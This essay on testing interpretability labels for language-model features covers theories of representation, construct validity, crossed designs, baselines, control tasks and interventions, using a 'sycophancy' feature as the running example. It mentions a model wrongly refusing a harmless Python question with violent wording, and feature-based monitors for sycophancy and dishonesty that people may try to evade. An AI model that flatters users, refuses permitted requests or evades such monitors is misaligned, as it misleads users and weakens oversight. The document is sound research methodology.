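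The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's state, so it would represent "fly or pellet", and the frog could never mistake a pellet for a fly. This is the *disjunction problem*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor published a first solution in 1987, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the asymmetric dependency theory. On this view, a person's "cat" state represents cats even if crumpled paper can also trigger it, because paper triggers it only because cats do. If cats stopped triggering the state, paper would stop too, but cats would still trigger it if paper stopped.

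This works less well for the frog. Flies trigger its cells only because they are small, dark and moving, so the theory seems to support that description over "fly". It would probably also support describing language model features by surface properties, since a user's intent can affect a model only through the text.

Another answer, based on *causal history*, is that a state represents whatever caused it while it was being learned. On this view, a later response to a pellet is a mistake. But a pellet thrown during learning would have triggered the state too, and the flies that did trigger it were also small, dark and moving. Similarly, if harmful intent and violent wording occurred together throughout a model's training data, the model's history gives no reason to prefer either label.

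Teleological theories appeal to function, usually meaning what something was selected for. The frog's cells helped its ancestors to eat, so they may represent food even when they respond to a pellet. Function allows for error because a thing can fail to perform its function, as a diseased heart does. The main objection, according to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are not determinate enough. "Detects food" and "detects small, dark, moving things" explain the survival of frogs equally well. Even closely related versions of the theory can assign different contents. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* compares a version on which a state represents what it has the function of being caused by with one on which it represents what it has the function of varying with.

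Some philosophers also find selection history unnecessary. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes a being that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp and is physically identical to a normal human. It has no history of selection, yet many people feel it would have thoughts about things.

The remaining answer appeals to how the state is used. The frog swallows what it catches, which suggests that the state represents food. Likewise, if a feature leads a model to refuse and to warn of danger, that suggests the feature represents harm. But as long as harmful intent and violent wording occur together, this behaviour is consistent with the feature representing either one. When the wording is violent but the intent is harmless, as in the Python question, and the model refuses, the refusal could still be described in two ways. Either the feature misrepresented the prompt as harmful,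 or it correctly represented a violent word and the later layers relied on a poor cue. The philosopher Frances Egan, in a discussion of *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, wrote that neither information-based nor function-based theories can pick out content as precise as people usually assume.

### Harding's criteria for language models

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, leaves this dispute open and turns three widely accepted conditions for representation into experiments. A model's activity represents a property if it carries *information* about the property, the model *uses* that information to perform a task, and the activity could *misrepresent* the property for a particular input.

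The information condition is the easiest to meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of smoke, which carries information about fire even if no one uses that information. Harding counts the condition as met if a probe for the property succeeds on new examples.

To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher reduces the information about that property while leaving the readings of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Reducing the information about whether the subject is singular should bring these closer to 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output has changed, but it still treats the subject as singular.

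To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct the activity and check whether the output improves. In an invented example, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If changing the activity from "verb" to "noun" makes the model more likely to accept the sentence, that supports the explanation.

A researcher could test the refused Python question in the same way, by shifting the activity from "harmful intent" towards "harmless intent". If the model now answers, and a probe for violent wording gives the same reading as before, the original activity probably misrepresented the user's intent. If the wording probe changes too, the researcher cannot tell from the experiment whether the activity represented intent or wording. Harding accepts that sometimes neither property can be changed without the other,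 and that it may then be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the activity represents. One possible remedy is to run the experiment on inputs that have one property but not the other.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that misrepresentation alone does not explain a failure. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because this makes claims less general. For labels on features, Harding's version seems safer on both points. Without the possibility of misrepresentation, one could redescribe any false alarm as the correct detection of something else. A feature might also play different roles in different tasks, serving as a sign of danger when a model decides whether to refuse and as a sign of violent vocabulary when it continues a crime story.

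Most disputes over labels do not depend on this philosophical question. If a feature responds to violent wording, including harmless uses, the labeller can write that down without deciding what the activity represents.

### Construct validity

Psychologists face a similar problem in measuring things they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety. In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl described *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures the concept it is named for. Psychologists have no perfect measure of anxiety to compare a test with, so they have to check predictions about its scores. For example, scores should rise before an examination and fall after successful treatment. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory of anxiety may be wrong. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) therefore describes construct validation as continuing empirical testing rather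 than a one-time certification.

Campbell and Fiske made part of this more concrete in 1959. They proposed measuring several concepts by several methods and correlating all the results. Measures of the same concept should agree with each other even when the methods differ (*convergent validity*), and should agree more with each other than with measures of neighbouring concepts (*discriminant validity*). These invented correlations show why the second requirement matters:

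| | Intent, by probe | Wording, by probe | Intent, by human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, by probe | 0.75 | | |
| Intent, by human rating | 0.50 | 0.55 | |
| Wording, by human rating | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The intent probe correlates more strongly with the wording probe (0.75) than with human ratings of intent (0.50), and the wording probe predicts those ratings slightly better than the intent probe does. The probes did not distinguish intent from wording, though people largely did. A researcher who checked the intent probe only against human ratings of intent might be satisfied with the 0.50 correlation and miss this problem.

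*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies requirements of this kind to 56 AI benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. Ye and colleagues describe two sycophancy benchmarks that would have trouble meeting the first requirement. SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least. Ye and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks measure different behaviours. One model's rankings are weak evidence, but they show that a model with a low score on one of these benchmarks may not have a low score on the other.

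Human ratings can also be a poor standard. Studies of sycophancy mostly leave out people's perceptions, as *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out, but including them may introduce a new confusion. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), people rated Gemini models' replies for both sycophancy and refusal. The less a rater thought a reply refused, the more sycophantic they tended to find it (a correlation of 0.71). In ratings by language models, the two were nearly unrelated. There were only five human raters, including the author and members of the author's family, so this is weak evidence about people in general. Still, if raters do confuse sycophancy with compliance, a feature for compliance could closely match their sycophancy ratings.

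*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a test of discriminant validity that compares a chatbot made more sycophantic with one made less so. A useful scale should distinguish the two, but Campbell and Fiske required something different for discriminant validity. A scale that measured only warmth might pass the same test if the more sycophantic chatbot was also warmer.

Their requirement also needs care when one concept is a component of another. A measure of sycophantic praise has to correlate with a measure of praise, so a high correlation does not show that they measure the same thing. A better test is whether the first measure adds information to the second. Vennemeyer and colleagues' full score for excessive praise identified the replies that two experienced teachers considered excessive with an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.758 for the amount of praise alone.

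## What tests should a label pass before it is relied on?

Testing a label means finding texts for which it and its rivals make different predictions. The test has six steps: writing down the rival labels, building a crossed design, comparing the feature with baselines and controls, trying new settings, intervening on the feature, and wording the label as narrowly as the evidence allows.

In a hypothetical case, a model asked to describe an SAE unit labels it "sycophancy" because the unit's top-activating examples are replies such as "You're right, it's 5" to users who were wrong.

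### Rival labels and a crossed design

Those examples also fit "agreement", "false answer" and "user's mistake". The researcher should write down what each label predicts before measuring anything, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

| The model... | Sycophancy | Agreement | False answer | User's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with a wrong claim | high | high | high | high |
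| agrees with a right claim | low | high | low | low |
| disagrees with a wrong claim | low | low | low | high |
| disagrees with a right claim | low | low | high | low |

This is the grid that Vennemeyer and colleagues used, again limited to questions that the model can answer. Here are invented averages for this unit and for a second one with the same label:

| The model... | First unit | Second unit |
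|---|---|---|
| agrees with a wrong claim | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| agrees with a right claim | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| disagrees with a wrong claim | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| disagrees with a right claim | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Two numbers summarise the first unit. The effect of agreement is the average difference between agreeing and disagreeing. The *interaction* is how much more a wrong claim matters when the model agrees than when it disagrees:

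$$\text{agreement} = \frac{(8.0-1.1)+(7.4-0.9)}{2} = 6.7, \qquad \text{interaction} = (8.0-7.4)-(1.1-0.9) = 0.4$$

A unit that tracks sycophancy should show a large interaction, because it should respond strongly only when the claim is wrong and the model agrees with it. The first unit responds to agreement almost regardless of the claim, so its label should be "agreement". For the second unit the interaction is (8.0 − 1.2) − (1.0 − 0.9) = 6.7, which fits sycophancy. The average effect of agreement on this unit is 3.65, but a researcher who reported only that figure would miss that the effect depends on whether the claim is wrong.

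With 50 replies in each cell and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.57, so an interaction of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. Detecting one that small four times out of five would take about 780 replies per cell. That is hardly worth doing, since the interaction would still be tiny compared with an agreement effect of 6.7.

An SAE unit can also produce an interaction by itself. Suppose that agreement adds 7 to a unit's input, a wrong claim adds another 7, and the unit subtracts 6. The result is 8 when both are present, 1 when only one is, and −6 when neither is, so the interaction is zero. ReLU then changes −6 to 0, and the interaction becomes 6. "Sycophancy" would fairly describe when this unit is strongly active, but that would not be evidence that the model itself combines the two signals. The researcher should therefore calculate the interaction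 before ReLU as well.

"False answer" is harder to rule out, because a unit that detected only false answers would also have a large interaction. The second unit's 0.9 in the last row does rule it out, but testing "endorses a false statement" needs another cell. For example, a user who says that the answer is 6 could ask the model to play along and confirm that it is 5. The reply would have the same words as a sycophantic one but would not defer to a mistaken belief. An average near 8 in this cell would count against "sycophancy", and an average near 1 would support it.

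*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, also recommends adding the condition that the original design left out while keeping everything else fixed. In that benchmark, the timing of a user's rebuttal varied together with whether the rebuttal named an answer, so no reanalysis of the existing data could have separated the two.

### Can something simpler do the same job?

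The simplest baseline is a classifier that counts words. A slightly stronger one uses a *sentence embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate, smaller model computes for a whole text. If either baseline scores as well as the feature, the feature's score is no evidence that it detects more than wording or topic.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used such baselines well in *Structured but Silent*. They trained probes to predict three things about a request before the model replied: whether it needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, as booking a flight does. The 1,600 training requests were split equally among the eight possible combinations. A prediction counted as right only if all three parts were right, so random guessing would score 12.5%.

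| | Ordinary requests | Requests with misleading cues |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 60% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83% | 39% |
| Sentence embedding | 84% | 37% |

Choo and colleagues tested probes on 220 misleading requests. One request gave the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock" and then asked for that number. The title suggests looking something up, but the answer is in the request. One language model wrote the requests, and a model from another company labelled them without seeing the intended labels. The researchers froze the set before testing anything on it, so they could not drop requests on which the probes failed.

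The probes' lead over the word counts grew from 11 to 22 percentage points when the wording was misleading, which is good evidence that the probes had learned more than word counts. But their scores fell by 34 points, so wording probably still influenced them, although the misleading requests may also have been harder in other ways.

The probe for changes in the world did best, scoring 97% on the requests designed to mislead it. But the labelling rules based this property on the explicit verbs in a request, so "find a hotel" did not count even if the user meant to book one. Because the labels were defined this way, a good verb detector would get nearly all of them right, so the 97% is weak evidence that the probe detects consequences.

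Choo and colleagues did not intervene on the activity, so the model may not use this information when it chooses a tool. Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, and their stylistic habits may have helped the probes. The baselines were also much simpler than an 8-billion-parameter model, so beating them does not rule out a correlate that takes some understanding to detect, such as agreement expressed without "yes" or "right".

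### Random directions, untrained models and shuffled labels

Comparing a feature with a random direction shows how much of a result almost any direction would have produced. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered a model with selected SAE features at several strengths. The effect grew steadily with strength in 51.8% of cases, close to the 46.6% for randomly chosen active features.

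*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* extended this idea to whole SAEs by fixing some parts at or near random values and training the rest. On a test of precise editing, these SAEs scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance.

Testing an untrained copy of the model shows how much one can read from the text alone. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes were 94% accurate on a trained model and 84% accurate on a randomly initialised one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic labels for SAE units often scored about as well on random models as on trained ones, and recommended making random baselines routine. For the invented unit, the test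 should measure how much better the trained model separates the four cells than an untrained copy does.

Shuffling the labels shows how much a flexible method can find by chance. The researcher assigns the label "sycophantic" to replies at random and repeats the whole analysis, including any search for the best unit or layer. Paulo and colleagues instead shuffled descriptions between SAE units, which reveals descriptions vague enough to fit almost any unit.

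### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a more structured version of shuffling. They studied probes that identified parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. In their *control task*, every word received a random part of speech and kept it throughout, so "cat" might count as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these assignments, and a probe could succeed only by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

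| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network could memorise almost any assignment, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was 5.4 points more selective.

Later papers questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the task rewards pure memorisation, because it gives a word like "love" only one part of speech, when in real sentences the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task was substantially lower with an untrained model, so this accuracy depends on the model's activity as well as on the probe.

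A more serious problem for safety labels is that random labels remove the link to the correlate along with the link to the concept. High selectivity can therefore reflect the correlate alone, although Barez and colleagues write that it indicates that the activity "genuinely encodes the target property". If the four cells of the sycophancy grid are equally common, a perfect detector of agreement has an AUROC of 0.83 for sycophancy and would get 0.5 with random labels. The difference, a selectivity of 0.33, would look impressive even though the detector cannot tell sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement.

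A control should preserve the suspected correlate's relationship to the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predicted success from a model's activity at different positions. Some positions had higher success rates, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control shuffled labels only among examples at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

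In the sycophancy example, a researcher would shuffle the labels "sycophantic" and "genuine" only among replies that agree. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only agreement and will score about 0.83. If the "sycophancy" probe also scores 0.83, its selectivity is zero.

### Easy tests and wide searches

If a feature passes a test perfectly, the test may be too easy to show which of the rival labels is correct. Munigety tested ten features as monitors for which name a model was about to give, and each had an AUROC of 1.00. But the negative prompts did not contain the name, so a detector of the word "Mary" would have done equally well. The features were better than word detectors, because they responded much less when the name appeared in the wrong role, but this was visible only in other measurements. The AUROC also did not fall on reworded prompts, although the false-alarm rate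 at a fixed threshold rose from 1% to 4%.

When a researcher searches many features, some will pass a test by chance. If they test 20,000 SAE units at the usual 5% threshold, about 1,000 will do so. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes two corrections. The first divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0000025 here and keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. This suits a claim about a particular unit. The second controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. At a rate of 5%, a list of 400 units should contain about 20 false positives at most, which is acceptable for exploration.

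Rare features need extra care because the usual statistical approximations work less well for them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) used simulations to check how often such a correction fails for SAE features, and for that reason repeated them without features that appeared in fewer than 1% of responses. The unit that scores highest in a search will also tend to look better than it is, so the researcher should measure it again on new texts.

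None of this rules out that the feature tracks a correlate instead of the labelled concept. An agreement effect of 6.7 would pass the strictest correction, but the label "sycophancy" would still be wrong.

### New settings

A label for sycophancy in arithmetic should be tested on geography, medical advice and long conversations, with the same alarm threshold throughout. Success in these settings is convincing only if the correlate does not carry over too. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives an example.

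Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models and kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. He then asked the model to judge whether one right and one wrong answer to each question were correct, and kept the pairs where its judgements were confident. Cases where the model judged a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right distinguish correctness from the model's own judgement.

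An ordinary difference in means mixes whether an answer is correct with whether the model endorses it, so Lu estimated a separate direction for each by averaging over both values of the other. He also built a direction from correctness labels alone. He tested directions from mathematics questions on questions about films, and vice versa. In all eight tests, the direction built from correctness labels alone ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87. This direction transferred well to new subjects, but it measured what the model believed about its answer.

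The judgement direction ranked the conflicting answers as expected in all eight tests, while the separate correctness direction did worse than chance at ranking them by correctness. This could happen if the two directions overlap and judgement has the stronger effect. The result held after controlling for length and for the probability the model assigned to its answer, and random directions and shuffled labels did not reproduce it. However, Lu studied only questions on which the model's answers varied, and he did not intervene on the model. The "judgement" direction might also reflect commitment to an answer, which the model can have without checking the answer.

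Detection and causal effect can also change separately. When Munigety rephrased his prompts, his features stayed almost as active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 on the log-odds scale. For each of eight new names, the most active feature was one of three outside his original ten.

### Intervening on the feature

Steering should also help distinguish the rival labels. If the unit represents agreement, steering with it should increase agreement with right and wrong claims alike, provided both rates start well below 100%. If it represents sycophancy, steering should increase agreement with wrong claims much more than with right ones.

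An edit can change more than the unit being tested. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that replacing a model's activity with an edited SAE reconstruction also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. A researcher can measure the effect of this loss by inserting the unedited reconstruction, or avoid the loss by subtracting only the unit's contribution from the original activity.

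*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that a label can pass a correlational test without being supported by an intervention. It labelled each SAE feature with the token (roughly, the word) that most often came next when the feature was active. This labelling test correctly rejected all 16 meaningless features, such as random directions. Of the 405 features that passed, ablation specifically impaired predictions of the labelled token for 45%, compared with 0.5% for similarly active features with other labels.

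The remaining 55% may still have had correct labels. The study checked its ablation test on directions calculated to affect a given word. The test detected 90% of them in the smaller model but often missed them in the larger one, so a negative result in the larger model is hard to interpret. A test that activated features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the labels.

A feature can also influence a probe more than the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), SAE features that matched a truth probe but not the model's own output mainly changed the probe's reading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found five features that passed one of two tests, for monitoring or for steering, and had no effect in the other. It advises testing each use separately and repeating the tests whenever the SAE is retrained.

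### Wording the label

After these tests, the first unit's label might read "model agrees with a user's factual claim, right or wrong (arithmetic and geography, English)". It should come with the layer and SAE version. This label is clumsier than "sycophancy", but an auditor can tell from it when not to rely on it. For a first look, a looser label is acceptable if it is clearly marked as provisional. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) offers its labels as short "interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

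Some published procedures name features according to the tests they have passed. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature a "candidate" when it correlates with a concept, "validated" when it passes tests on new data with matched controls, and "causal" when interventions confirm that the model uses it. Other fields could usefully copy these names so that readers know how far each feature has been tested.

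Munigety's method has five stages: design, extraction of features, causal validation, robustness and deployment. Its main advantages are that it fixes hypotheses in advance and separates robust detection from robust causal effects. It does not require researchers to test rival labels or use a crossed design, so a feature that represents agreement could pass all five stages while labelled "sycophancy". Fixing hypotheses in advance helps less when they allow every outcome. For example, one of Munigety's hypotheses was that ablation would have a large effect, a partial effect or none.

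The deployment stage adds a calculation that the six steps lack. If a share *p* of cases are errors, the expected cost of a monitor per case is

$$p\,(1-\text{detection rate})\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,(\text{false-alarm rate})\,c_{\text{alarm}}$$

Munigety assumed that 2% of cases were errors, that a missed error cost $50 and that checking a false alarm cost $0.42. Suppose the agreement unit is used to monitor 1,000 replies under these assumptions, and it flags all 20 sycophantic replies and 392 honest ones. Checking the false alarms would cost about $165, whereas missing all 20 sycophantic replies would cost $1,000. The monitor is worth having, but 95% of the replies it flags are honest.

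### How much testing is enough?

The necessary tests depend on what people will do with the label. These costs are rough estimates, except for the SAE, which took *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* about 12 hours to train on one A100, a data-centre chip:

| Test | Main cost | Exploration | Monitoring | Claim about motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival labels and about 20 difficult texts | an hour or two | yes | yes | yes |
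| Word-count and embedding baselines | minutes, once labelled data exist | optional | yes | yes |
| Full crossed design | days of writing and checking labels | no | yes | yes |
| Random directions and shuffled labels | computing time, usually modest | after a wide search | yes | yes |
| Untrained model | minutes for a probe, 12 hours for a new SAE | no | optional | yes |
| New settings | new labelled data for each | no | yes, with real traffic | yes |
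| Steering and ablation | many model runs, and judging the replies | no | only if people will steer with it | yes |

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) suggests a reasonable minimum test for exploration. It checked most of its expert-chosen features on eight texts with the concept, eight close lookalikes without it, and four neutral texts. Eight replies agreeing with correct claims would have been enough to show that the first unit's label was wrong.

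Anyone using a feature as a monitor needs to measure its rates of misses and false alarms on the traffic it will see, including texts by people trying to evade it. They don't need to prove that the model uses the feature. However, an auditor who wants to treat the feature's inactivity as evidence of honesty must first check that it activates on known cases of the same kind of dishonesty.

A claim about motives needs to pass every test in the table and some further ones. Even if the second unit passed all the tests in the table, that would support only the label "agrees with a claim that it would otherwise reject". If "wants the user's approval" is the right label, the unit should also be less active when the user welcomes correction, when the same claim comes from a textbook, and when the user will never see the answer. The researcher would also need positive controls in which the text implies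 the motive without naming it, and the same result in more than one model.
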